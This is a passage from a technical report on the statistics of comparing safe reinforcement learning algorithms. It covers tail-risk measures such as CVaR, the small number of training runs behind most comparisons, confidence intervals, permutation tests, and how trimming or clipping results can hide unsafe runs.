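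The number attached to CVaR is also ambiguous. It can be the share of episodes in the tail, as in this report's 0.1, or the share outside it. Santara and colleagues write 0.9 for the worst 10 per cent, and Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, write 0.95 for the worst 5 per cent. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses both meanings in its formulas. In its results, CVaR at 0.25 is higher than CVaR at 0.5 in every row, so the numbers there are tail shares.

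Some algorithms also use a CVaR during training, typically a neural network's prediction of future cost from the current situation, with distant costs discounted. An algorithm can keep that prediction under 25 and still produce a policy whose measured CVaR is far above 25.

### Tails over episodes and tails over runs

CVaR over episodes measures how badly one finished policy can behave. Chan and colleagues compute CVaR over runs by averaging the worst final performances across all runs. This matters to someone who can train only once and might get a bad run.

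With five or ten runs, CVaR over runs at 0.1 is the cost of the worst run, because the worst 10 per cent is no more than one run. The tail contains two runs only when there are at least twenty. Like peak cost, the cost of the worst run tends to rise with the number of runs sampled. If run costs are normally distributed, it is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean with three runs and 1.54 with ten.

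Many comparisons involve both kinds of tail, because each of several runs has its own 100 test episodes. Researchers can average the CVaRs of the individual runs, or pool all the episodes and take the worst 10 per cent. The two methods can give very different results.

Tetteh and Fleming compute CVaR for each run and average the results. They trained SAC-Lagrangian three times on Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, and report an average CVaR of 97 with a standard deviation of 137 across runs. Costs cannot be negative, and three non-negative numbers with a mean of 97 cannot have a standard deviation above about 137 (dividing by the number of runs, as they do). One run must therefore have had a CVaR of about 290, and the other two had CVaRs close to zero. The average mean cost was 70, so the bad run's mean cost was about 210. If the 300 episodes were pooled, almost all of the worst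 30 would come from that run, and the pooled CVaR would be between 210 and 290.

The figure of 97 is an average over three policies, none of which had a tail close to it. The pooled figure describes the risk to someone who trains once and deploys the result without testing it. The pooled figure is never lower than the average, because pooling picks the 30 highest-cost episodes overall, while averaging uses the ten worst from each of the three runs.

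Averaging per-run CVaRs can rank two algorithms in the opposite order from pooling all their episodes. Suppose each of algorithm X's three runs has ten episodes with a cost of 110 and 90 episodes with a cost of zero. Two of Y's runs have no cost, and every episode in its third run costs 240. Averaging the per-run CVaRs gives 110 for X and 80 for Y, so Y looks safer. Pooling the episodes gives 110 for X and 240 for Y, so X looks safer.

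### Five algorithms on PointGoal1

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on PointGoal1, the navigation task used for the CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian figures in the first section. All five limit only the mean, and the budget is 25. The table shows averages over runs.

| Algorithm | Runs | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3 | 19 | 139 | 2.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 47 | 110 | 25.7 |
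| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 48 | 116 | 25.4 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 52 | 134 | 25.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 55 | 229 | 10.2 |

CPO is the safest of the five algorithms by mean cost and the only one within budget. But it ranks fourth by CVaR, and its return is about a ninth of what the best three achieve. None of the five is close to tail-safe, since even the lowest CVaR is 4.4 times the budget.

The two rankings differ only in the position of CPO. The other four algorithms are in the same order by mean cost and by CVaR. CPO's CVaR is only 5 above FOCOPS's, so CPO's fourth place may be luck.

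The averages do show that the algorithms fail in different ways. TRPO-Lagrangian routinely exceeds the budget, while CPO incurs little cost in most episodes and a great deal in a few. CPO's mean of 19 over 100 episodes gives a total cost of 1,900, and its ten worst episodes account for 1,390 of that, or 73 per cent. Its other 90 episodes average about 6 each. TRPO-Lagrangian's ten worst episodes account for only 23 per cent of its total, and its other 90 still average 40 each.

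CVaR at 0.1 can be at most ten times the mean, because the total cost of the ten worst episodes cannot exceed the total for all 100. Tetteh and Fleming report a ratio of 10.2 on a task in which a robot pushes a box. The excess over ten must come from dividing by a rounded mean of 20, but the ratio still shows that practically all of the cost fell in the ten worst episodes.

The ranking of three algorithms reverses completely on PointGoal2, a harder version of the navigation task. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own test algorithm, penalises the predicted tail of future cost and explores optimistically.

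| PointGoal2, three runs each | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55 | 475 | −0.2 |
| OQ-SAC | 58 | 358 | 4.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 90 | 297 | 5.5 |

The tails of SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian differ by 178, with a standard error of about 85 based on the variation between runs. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since each algorithm has only three runs. As on PointGoal1, the algorithm with the lowest mean cost hardly does the task.

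### Why navigation tails are harder to control

Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches on navigation to see whether training with a stricter or more tail-aware constraint could fix these tails. One minimises predicted violations wherever the policy seems unable to stay safe. Another adds the remaining safety budget to the information the policy receives and penalises the robot once the budget runs out. A third adjusts the Lagrangian multiplier according to the worst recent episodes instead of the mean. The last trains a network to predict the distribution of future cost for each action.

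None of the measured settings was tail-safe. As each penalty grew stronger, return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. In 40 test episodes per task, the worst navigation episodes accumulated violations over much of their length rather than in one brief collision. Each of the 38 training runs in this study used a different setting or task, so the result covers many conditions but provides little evidence about variation between seeds.

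Results were much better on locomotion, where a robot must run without breaking a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868 and no cost in any test episode included in the main results. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 3,255 but a mean cost of 308 and a CVaR of 597. A specialised algorithm may not be necessary, though. SAC-Lagrangian also produced tail-safe policies on HalfCheetah and Hopper when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a budget of 10 or 5 and still tested it against 25, although they had only one run per setting. This can work because the CVaR can be at most ten times the mean cost, so a mean cost of 2.5 would guarantee a CVaR of no more than 25.

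Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can come within budget when a policy often produces episodes with both low cost and high return. A running robot, for example, can slow down slightly and still earn most of its reward. In 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and 99.5 per cent of episodes on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, but in only 7 per cent on PointButton1, where the robot presses buttons among obstacles. This explanation is plausible, but every task with a controlled tail was a locomotion task and every failure was a navigation task, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

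Another experiment varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one OQ-SAC run for each number. With one hazard, 90 per cent of episodes were within budget and CVaR was 41. With two hazards, 94 per cent were within budget, but CVaR was 116. At most six episodes were over budget in the two-hazard run, so their average cost must have been at least 177 to produce that CVaR. The two-hazard policy looks safer by the share of episodes within budget but much less safe by CVaR. Its return of −0.4 means that the robot again made no progress.

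Tetteh and Fleming call an algorithm safe on a task only if every run is tail-safe, which brings back the problem of unequal numbers of runs. On Walker2d, OQ-SAC failed because one of its five runs had a CVaR of 28.3, while SAC-Lagrangian passed with only three runs. If they had picked three of OQ-SAC's five runs at random, it would have passed 40 per cent of the time.

### How often the mean and the tail agree

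A researcher who reports only mean cost could argue that scoring the tail usually gives the same ranking, and the BCPPO experiments support this. Hou and colleagues trained seven algorithms on five tasks, with five runs each, producing 175 final policies. For 18 of these policies, the mean cost was within budget but the CVaR exceeded it. They report that most combinations of algorithm and task did not show this pattern.

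The published averages agree even more closely on order. Seven algorithms make 21 pairs on each of the five tasks, or 105 in all, and mean cost and CVaR order only five of those pairs differently. Four of the five involve WCSAC, an algorithm trained to limit CVaR, which Hou and colleagues reimplemented and which performed poorly on several tasks.

The count of 18 still matters because it is about 10 per cent of all policies, and only policies that met the mean budget could be counted, so the share among those must be higher. If two thirds of the policies had met the mean budget, about 15 per cent of those would have been unsafe in the tail. Algorithms can also exceed the limits even when the two measures agree on their order. On PointGoal1, the mean and the tail rank four algorithms in the same order, and all four exceed both limits.

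The close agreement may be partly due to how Hou and colleagues designed the cost. They replaced the tasks' own safety costs with a small penalty for large actions at every step, plus a spike when the robot's sensor readings become unusually large. A penalty at every step makes episodes more alike, which brings the mean and the tail closer together. They describe this cost as a stress test, not a model of physical hazards. They also ran only 20 test episodes per policy, so their CVaR, the mean of the worst 5 per cent, is the cost of the single worst episode.

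Reversals are more common with the costs built into Safety-Gymnasium. Tetteh and Fleming's main comparison covers three algorithms on eight tasks, giving 24 pairs. The mean and the CVaR order six of these pairs differently, five in navigation and one in locomotion. Some of the six are near ties, such as tail costs of 245 and 242 on PointButton1. Together, the two studies suggest that the mean is often a fair guide to the order of the tails, but is less reliable where a robot can occasionally spend much of an episode in a hazard.

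### How little data a tail estimate uses

In an evaluation of 100 episodes, CVaR at 0.1 is the average of only the ten highest costs. With three runs, the reported average depends on 30 episodes. Rare events may not occur at all. If an event has a probability of 1 per cent per episode, the chance of missing it in 100 independent episodes is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent.

Finding no such event is also weak evidence that it cannot happen. If the event occurs in 3 per cent of episodes, a sample of 100 episodes will contain none about 5 per cent of the time. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on the event rate after 100 episodes without an event is therefore about 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 episodes without an event.

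Suppose a policy is unsafe at all 1,000 steps in 1 per cent of its episodes and at none in the rest. Its true mean cost is 10, well within budget, and its true CVaR at 0.1 is 100. An evaluation of 100 episodes will give a CVaR of 0 in 37 per cent of cases, 100 in 37 per cent, and 200 or more in 26 per cent. If two copies of this policy were tested on separate sets of episodes, their scores would differ 69 per cent of the time, by at least 100, which could easily look like a large gap in safety in a table of results.

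The estimate is also too low on average. For example, if a policy has an independent one-in-ten chance of a cost of 200 in each episode, and otherwise no cost, its true CVaR at 0.1 is 200. If fewer than ten of 100 episodes are bad, zeros fill the rest of the tail and lower the estimate. If more than ten are bad, the estimate stays at 200, so the errors do not cancel.

| Test episodes | Episodes in the tail | Average estimate (true value 200) |
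|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 149 |
| 100 | 10 | 176 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 192 |

The bias is severe in this example because the bad episodes make up exactly the tail share. It is smaller for smoother distributions, but a short evaluation still tends to make the tail look safer than it is, whereas frequent evaluation makes peak cost look worse. Averaging over more runs does not remove the bias in the tail estimate, because each run's estimate has the same downward bias.

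Tetteh and Fleming, like Hou and colleagues, reuse a fixed list of random seeds for their test episodes, so all the policies on a task start from the same set of situations. This makes comparisons fairer, because no algorithm gets an easier set by luck. But if the list leaves out a dangerous layout, no algorithm is tested on it, and adding more algorithms will not reveal it.

### Choosing the share of episodes in the tail

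Even with unlimited data, two researchers could rank the same policies differently if one averages the worst half of the episodes and the other the worst tenth. In an invented example, policy P receives a penalty of 100 in 10 per cent of episodes and none in the rest. Policy Q receives a penalty of 60 in 10 per cent of episodes, 20 in another 40 per cent and none in the rest. Policy R receives a penalty of 45 in every episode.

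| Policy | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Q | 14 | 28 | 36 | 60 |
| R | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

P is the safest at a share of 0.5, Q at 0.25 and R at 0.1. The order at 0.1 is the reverse of the order at 0.5. R ranks safest at small shares because its worst episodes are no worse than its ordinary ones, although it exceeds a budget of 25 every time.

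McCarthy and colleagues built a small maze in which an algorithm faces a similar choice. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. If the guard appears 10 per cent of the time, the short path has a mean cost of 3.8 and is slightly safer on average. But its CVaR is 5.6 over the worst half of outcomes and 20 over the worst tenth, so the long path is safer by both tail measures. If the guard appears 15 per cent of the time, the short path's mean cost rises to 4.7 and the long path is safer by all three measures.

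Three algorithms were trained ten times each in this maze. With the guard at 10 per cent, SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the mean cost, never settled on the long path. WCSAC settled on it in three runs, and ORAC, which adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC, did so in eight. WCSAC often got stuck and took neither path, so it avoided the cost of both.

On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, McCarthy and colleagues found that the tail share made little difference to the order. They used ten runs, 100 test episodes per run, shorter episodes of 400 steps and a budget of 10. SAC-Lagrangian had the highest cost by the mean and at both tail shares. These are the PointGoal1 results for the versions of WCSAC and ORAC trained to limit CVaR at 0.5:

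| PointGoal1, budget 10 | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| ORAC | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |

ORAC scores better on the mean and WCSAC scores better on both tails, but the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so the two are effectively tied. The tail share has a clearer effect on compliance, since both algorithms are within budget at a share of 0.5 and over it at 0.25. A claim that either one "satisfies the CVaR constraint" is therefore incomplete unless it states the share.

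A smaller share comes closer to measuring catastrophes, but it leaves fewer episodes to average. And no share will isolate a hazard that occurs in almost every episode. In a test by McCarthy and colleagues, an algorithm controls a building's temperature, and each episode is a simulated month in which the power is out about 10 per cent of the time. Even the worst 5 per cent of episodes therefore mix outages with normal operation. WCSAC and ORAC had nearly equal CVaRs at 0.05, 700 and 703. Only a separate measure for outages could show that, while the power was out, WCSAC let the temperature leave the comfort band 70 per cent of the time and ORAC 65 per cent.

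## Comparing algorithms on a few training runs

Whichever safety measure a researcher chooses, each training run is reduced to one number, and a comparison of two algorithms usually uses only three, five or ten runs of each. With so few runs, the less safe algorithm can easily rank first by chance, and some standard statistical methods become unreliable.

### The run as the unit of replication

Training an algorithm three times and testing each policy on 100 episodes gives 300 episode costs but only three outcomes of training. If an unlucky seed produces an unsafe policy, it affects all 100 of that policy's episodes.

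With $n$ runs and $m$ test episodes per run, the variance of the overall mean cost is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the runs' true mean costs and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation of episode costs under one policy. Take 20 for the first and 50 for the second. Three runs of 100 episodes then give a standard error of 11.9. A researcher who treated the 300 episodes as independent would calculate 3.1 and think the result almost four times as precise as it is. Testing each policy on 10,000 episodes lowers the true standard error only to 11.6. Two more runs, with 100 episodes each, lower it to 9.2.

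Checkpoints don't add replication either. If a run goes wrong early, its next ten checkpoints may all be bad for the same reason.

The episode is the right unit for the narrower question of which of two finished policies to deploy. Because the policies are fixed, somebody choosing between them can compare their episodes directly. They can't tell from this comparison what either algorithm would produce in another training run.

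*Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known warning about comparing algorithms on a few training runs. They trained TRPO, a standard algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that so large a difference should almost never occur by chance.

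### An interval for the mean

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for an algorithm's mean score is

$$\bar{x}\pm t_{n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n$ runs, $s$ their sample standard deviation (dividing by $n-1$) and $t_{n-1}$ the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The half-width is 2.48 sample standard deviations with three runs, 1.24 with five and 0.72 with ten.

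Going from three runs to five halves the interval. Most of the gain comes from the multiplier $t_{n-1}$, which falls from 4.30 to 2.78. The multiplier is large for small samples because $s$ is then a poor estimate of the true standard deviation. With three normally distributed runs, $s$ is less than half the true value 22 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for five runs and about 1 per cent for ten.

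Many papers shade one standard error on either side of the mean instead. With three runs, that band contains the true mean only 58 per cent of the time. Widening it to 1.96 standard errors, the textbook value for large samples, raises the figure to 81 per cent.

Because the CRAX benchmark is fast, Tomilin and colleagues could measure how much extra runs help. They trained every algorithm 20 times on every task at the lowest difficulty, and expressed the half-width of the 95 per cent interval as a percentage of the mean final score. This percentage averaged about 90 with two runs, 40 with three and 22 with five. The drop from 40 to 22 is close to what the t formula predicts.

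On the reaching and block-pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty because the first three happened to agree. A researcher who stopped after three runs could not have known that the agreement was luck.

On the hardest tasks, the half-width was about 30 per cent of the mean with both ten and twenty runs. If the later runs had varied only as much as the first ten, it should have shrunk by about a third. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the remaining width to runs in which the agent fails to learn a useful policy. Such failures are rare enough that a small sample may contain none.

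These percentages average reward and cost together, so they don't show how precise a comparison of cost alone would be. A percentage of the mean is also a poor measure of spread for very safe algorithms, because their mean cost is close to zero and even a tiny spread can be several times larger.

### One seed against three: RepNoise and BECON

A comparison of two defences for language models shows how much a ranking can depend on a single seed. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) proposed BECON, which trains a model before release so that later fine-tuning on harmful examples has less effect. They compared it with RepNoise, an earlier defence with the same aim. In each test they fine-tuned the protected model on harmful data, asked it 699 malicious questions and recorded the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful, so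 a lower score is safer.

To save computing time, Nguyen and colleagues used one seed for the main results. They tested six values for the number of passes through the harmful data and six for the learning rate. BECON had the lower (better) score in eight of these twelve results and RepNoise in four. They then repeated two of those four using three seeds.

| Attack | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
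|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 passes | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

In both settings, RepNoise looks much safer on the first seed and less safe on the other two. The single-seed results show RepNoise ahead by almost 25 points at a learning rate of 0.00005.

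In that same setting, RepNoise has a slightly lower mean over three seeds because one very good run offsets two poor ones, but BECON has the lower score on two of the three seeds. Somebody who can apply the defence only once would probably prefer BECON, whose scores hardly vary. Somebody who can produce several protected models, attack each one and release the most resistant might prefer RepNoise, if the variation comes from training the defence and not from the attack.

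More test questions would not have settled the ranking. At a score of 30 per cent, 699 independent questions give a standard error of about 1.7 points, far less than RepNoise's variation between seeds.

Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat any of the eight results BECON won, so any lucky wins would have gone unnoticed. After 100 passes, for example, BECON led by 52.50 to 55.79 on one seed, which is a small margin if RepNoise varies as much there as in the table. More seeds could also have helped BECON, since the first seed was unusually favourable to RepNoise in both settings they repeated.

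Three runs can be enough when the effect is large compared with the spread. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues attacked the model Qwen2-7B with fine-tuning data that mixed harmless and harmful examples, and trained a simplified version of BECON three times. In the case where it helped least, the harmful score still fell from 14.54 to 3.62 (standard deviation 1.47). The t half-width is about 3.7 points, much less than the drop of 10.9. The undefended model's score would need to vary far more than the defended model's for chance to explain this difference.

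### Why the bootstrap is unreliable here

For RepNoise after 20 passes, the t interval extends from −4.5 to 69.2, although a percentage cannot be negative. The formula assumes that results are normally distributed across runs, and RepNoise's may be far from normal. The *bootstrap* is a popular way to avoid this assumption. A computer draws $n$ runs at random from the $n$ observed ones, allowing repeats, and averages their results. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

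With a large sample this works well, because the observed runs resemble the whole distribution. But three runs allow only 10 distinct resamples and five allow 126, however many times the computer draws. (The general count is $\binom{2n-1}{n}$.)

With three runs, one draw in 27, or 3.7 per cent, consists of the lowest run three times. That is more than the 2.5 per cent that the interval cuts off at each end, so the 95 per cent interval extends from the lowest run to the highest. For RepNoise at a learning rate of 0.00005, this interval is 9.63 to 46.21. If runs are distributed symmetrically, all three fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75 per cent of the time. With five normally distributed runs, the figure is roughly 85 per cent.

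A bootstrap interval also cannot extend beyond the worst run observed. This is a drawback in a safety comparison, where the main worry may be a kind of failure that hasn't occurred yet.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how the number of runs affects the chances of a false alarm and of a missed difference. For small samples, they recommended Welch's t-test over the bootstrap. Welch's t-test allows the two algorithms' results to have different spreads.

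The bootstrap is more defensible for an average over many tasks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended resampling the runs of each task separately and then averaging over tasks. With three runs on each of eight tasks, there are $10^8$ distinct resamples. That can make the interval for the overall average reasonable, but it doesn't help support a claim about a single task.

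### The exact permutation test

A permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If RepNoise and BECON were equivalent, the two labels would be arbitrary, and any three of the six scores after 20 passes could equally well have been RepNoise's. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the observed difference in means, which is 32.33 − 25.55 = 6.78.
2. List every way to give three of the six scores the label RepNoise. There are 20.
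3. Calculate the difference in means for each of the 20.
4. Count those at least as large as 6.78 in either direction. There are eight, so the p-value is 8/20, or 0.40.

Differences this large are common when the labels are assigned at random, so these six scores provide little evidence that BECON is safer on average. At the learning rate of 0.00005, all 20 labellings give a difference at least as large as the observed 0.75, so the p-value is 1.

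In an exact permutation test, the p-value is smallest when every run of one algorithm is better than every run of the other. Only the actual labelling and its mirror image are then as extreme as the observed result. Three runs per algorithm allow 20 labellings, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05 however large the gap. Five runs per algorithm allow 252 labellings, and the smallest p-value is 0.008. Henderson and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.0016 from two groups of five, which is smaller than any exact permutation test could have given.

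The simplified BECON's improvement of 10.9 points would also have a p-value of at least 0.10. This doesn't make the improvement doubtful. The t interval is more precise because it assumes that results across runs are roughly normally distributed, and a reader has to decide whether that assumption is plausible.

A small p-value means the two distributions probably differ, but they might differ in spread and not in the mean. Researchers can use another statistic, such as the cost of the worst run, in the same procedure, provided they choose it before seeing the results.

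### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers often train both algorithms with the same list of seeds and compare the results seed by seed. If $\rho$ is the correlation between scores that share a seed, the variance of one paired difference is

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

Pairing therefore increases precision only if $\rho$ is positive. A shared seed may give both algorithms the same initial network and the same first layouts. But the algorithms soon take different actions and use the random numbers differently, so the finished policies may have little in common.

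Pairing the RepNoise and BECON runs by seed would have made the comparison less precise. It raises the standard error of the mean difference from 8.6 to 9.5 after 20 passes, and from 11.6 to 12.0 at the learning rate of 0.00005. Three pairs are far too few to estimate a correlation, but these show no sign that sharing a seed helped.

Pairing also halves the degrees of freedom for the t interval, from $2n-2$ with two separate groups of equal spread to $n-1$ with $n$ pairs. To make up for that, the correlation within pairs has to exceed roughly 0.58 with three pairs, 0.31 with five or 0.14 with ten.

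The disadvantage of pairing is greater in an exact test. The paired version swaps labels only within each pair, so $n$ pairs allow only $2^n$ arrangements.

| Runs per algorithm | Smallest two-sided p, unpaired | Smallest two-sided p, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

Five paired runs cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level even if one algorithm wins on every seed. Pairing makes more sense when what the runs share keeps affecting training, for example when both algorithms start from the same partly trained policy. Testing finished policies on the same layouts is also worthwhile, but it reduces only evaluation noise, not the variation between runs.

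### Many algorithms and many measures

Four algorithms make six pairs, so comparing every pair on five safety measures takes 30 tests. If the algorithms were all equivalent and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a researcher should expect 1.5 false alarms. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one would be 79 per cent. But safety measures overlap, since peak cost and accumulated violation come from the same curves. The overlap lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, but not the expected number.

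The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/30, or 0.0017. It limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent, whether or not the measures are correlated. Six runs per algorithm cannot meet this threshold in an unpaired permutation test, because their smallest possible p-value is 0.0022. Seven can, but only if every run of one algorithm scores higher than every run of the other, or if a single neighbouring pair is out of order (p = 0.0012).

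Making fewer comparisons takes less compute than training more runs. If the researcher names one measure in advance, six comparisons remain and the threshold rises to 0.0083, which five runs per algorithm can just meet. If the researcher tests only whether one new algorithm beats three others on that measure, the threshold is 0.0167.

Repeated tests during training raise the same problem. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) proposed PBRR, which corrects a badly specified reward function by collecting preferences between pairs of behaviours. They tested it on four simulated tasks, including insulin dosing and lockdown policy. They report that on three of the tasks, PBRR beat every baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least one iteration. This is a weak criterion, because ten independent tests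 at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive 40 per cent of the time. A more convincing result is that no baseline outperformed PBRR on any task after the first round of preferences, since noise alone should have produced some defeats too.

### How many runs a difference requires

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. If both algorithms have a standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between two means of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For significance at the 5 per cent level, the observed difference must be about 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 per cent chance of reaching that, the true difference $\Delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for $n$ gives

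$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to language models whose scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per algorithm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99.

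As Verma points out, $\sigma$ must be the standard deviation between independent runs. If the formula instead uses the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions, the number of runs it gives is meaningless.

The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples because it treats $\sigma$ as known. A t-test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 3.1 standard deviations with three runs per algorithm, 2.0 with five and 1.3 with ten.

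One caption in Verma's book describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three runs, but the table itself correctly rates the same result as only suggestive and requires 16 runs. With a standard deviation of 5, three runs per algorithm would detect a 5-point difference only about one time in six. The observed difference would typically have to be about 11 points to count as significant, more than twice the true difference. Significant results from very small experiments therefore tend to exaggerate the difference.

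On CRAX's block-pushing task, PPOLag's final cost was 2.3 units below PPOPID's. If their costs vary as much as the average figures for that task suggest, the same formula shows that it would take around 200 runs of each algorithm to establish that PPOLag's cost is really lower. Tomilin and colleagues report that a run of ordinary PPO on the reaching task takes 13 minutes. At that speed, the 400 runs would take less than four days on one graphics processor, but the difference may be too small to justify running them.

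Reducing the spread between runs can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that storing a model's weights in a 4-bit format lowered the standard deviation between runs to about a third. Because the number of runs needed depends on $\sigma^2$, it fell from 56 to about 7. This only helps if the steadier version is still the system that the comparison is about. Easier layouts would also reduce the spread of a safety measure, but partly by removing the failures that the experiment should detect.

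### The interquartile mean and discarded runs

Another way to get a narrower interval is to give extreme runs less weight. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the *interquartile mean* (IQM), which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They were concerned with reward, where one unusually high score can dominate an average over many games. The IQM limits the effect of such scores and uses more of the data than the median does.

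The IQM discards the quarter of runs with the highest costs, which can include the most important runs for safety. Suppose eight runs of algorithm A have final costs of 10, 10, 12, 12, 14, 14, 20 and 300, while all eight runs of B have a cost of 24. The IQM is 13 for A and 24 for B, so A looks safer and both appear to be within a budget of 25. The ordinary mean is 49 for A and 24 for B. One of A's runs produced a policy whose cost was 12 times the budget, and the IQM would still be 13 if that cost were 3,000.

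Averaging over tasks can hide even more. If an algorithm is very unsafe on two tasks out of eight and safe on the rest, all its runs on those two tasks can fall into the worst quarter of runs, which the IQM discards. The IQM still summarizes a typical run reasonably well, but a safety comparison that uses it should also report the worst runs.

Outlier filters have the same effect and leave more room for judgement. In the RepNoise results, the first seed looks like an outlier. Without it, the means at the learning rate of 0.00005 become 44.2 for RepNoise and 33.0 for BECON, and a near tie becomes a clear win for BECON. Three results are too few to show whether the first was a fluke or something that happens in one RepNoise run out of three.

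A formal rule for dropping outliers doesn't solve this problem. No run in a sample of $n$ can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.15 for three runs and 1.79 for five. A rule that drops anything beyond two standard deviations therefore can't remove any run, however extreme, from a sample of fewer than six.

Researchers can legitimately exclude a run for reasons such as a power cut or a full disk. They should set the exclusion rule before they see the scores and report how many runs it removed. In a safety comparison, they should not exclude a run because the policy failed to learn, since a user who trains the algorithm may get the same failure.

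Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept extreme results in their main figure but clipped them. The figure averages three runs per method on a scale where 0 is the return of a reference policy and 1 is the return of a policy trained on the true objective. Values are clipped to between −1 and 1. Runs of 0.9, 0.8 and −20 average −6.1, but the figure would show 0.23 if the clipping comes before the averaging, or −1 if it comes afterwards. Either way, a disastrous insulin policy would look no worse than a poor one. An appendix gives the unclipped returns, which are the better guide to harm.

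More runs make rare failures easier to find, provided that nobody trims the extreme results afterwards. If one training run in five fails badly, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 49 per cent with three runs and 87 per cent with nine. If only one of the nine runs failed, the interquartile mean would discard it.

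## Telling a real disagreement between measures from noise

A ranking reversal occurs when one algorithm looks safer on one measure and the other looks safer on a second measure. Researchers estimate the difference on each measure from a few runs. When the true differences are small, the signs of the estimates depend largely on chance, so even two equally safe algorithms will often swap places. Anyone who finds a reversal therefore needs to know how often chance alone would produce one.

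### How often equally safe algorithms swap places

Suppose A and B are equally safe by two measures, such as final cost and peak cost. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the estimated differences between them, each divided by its standard error. If these are jointly normal with correlation $r$, we can write them as

$$D_1=Z_1,\qquad D_2=r\,Z_1+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z_2,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Plot $(Z_1,Z_2)$ as a point in the plane. Its direction from the origin is equally likely to be any angle. $D_1$ is positive on one side of a line through the origin, and $D_2$ is positive on one side of a second line. The lines cross at an angle $\theta$ whose cosine is $r$. The signs differ when the point falls into either of two opposite wedges between the lines, each $\theta$ wide, so

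$$P(\text{reversal})=\frac{2\theta}{2\pi}=\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}.$$

| Correlation $r$ | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

If two algorithms are equally safe, two measures are as likely to rank them in opposite orders after a hundred runs as after ten. More runs make the estimated difference on each measure smaller, but its sign is still a matter of chance.

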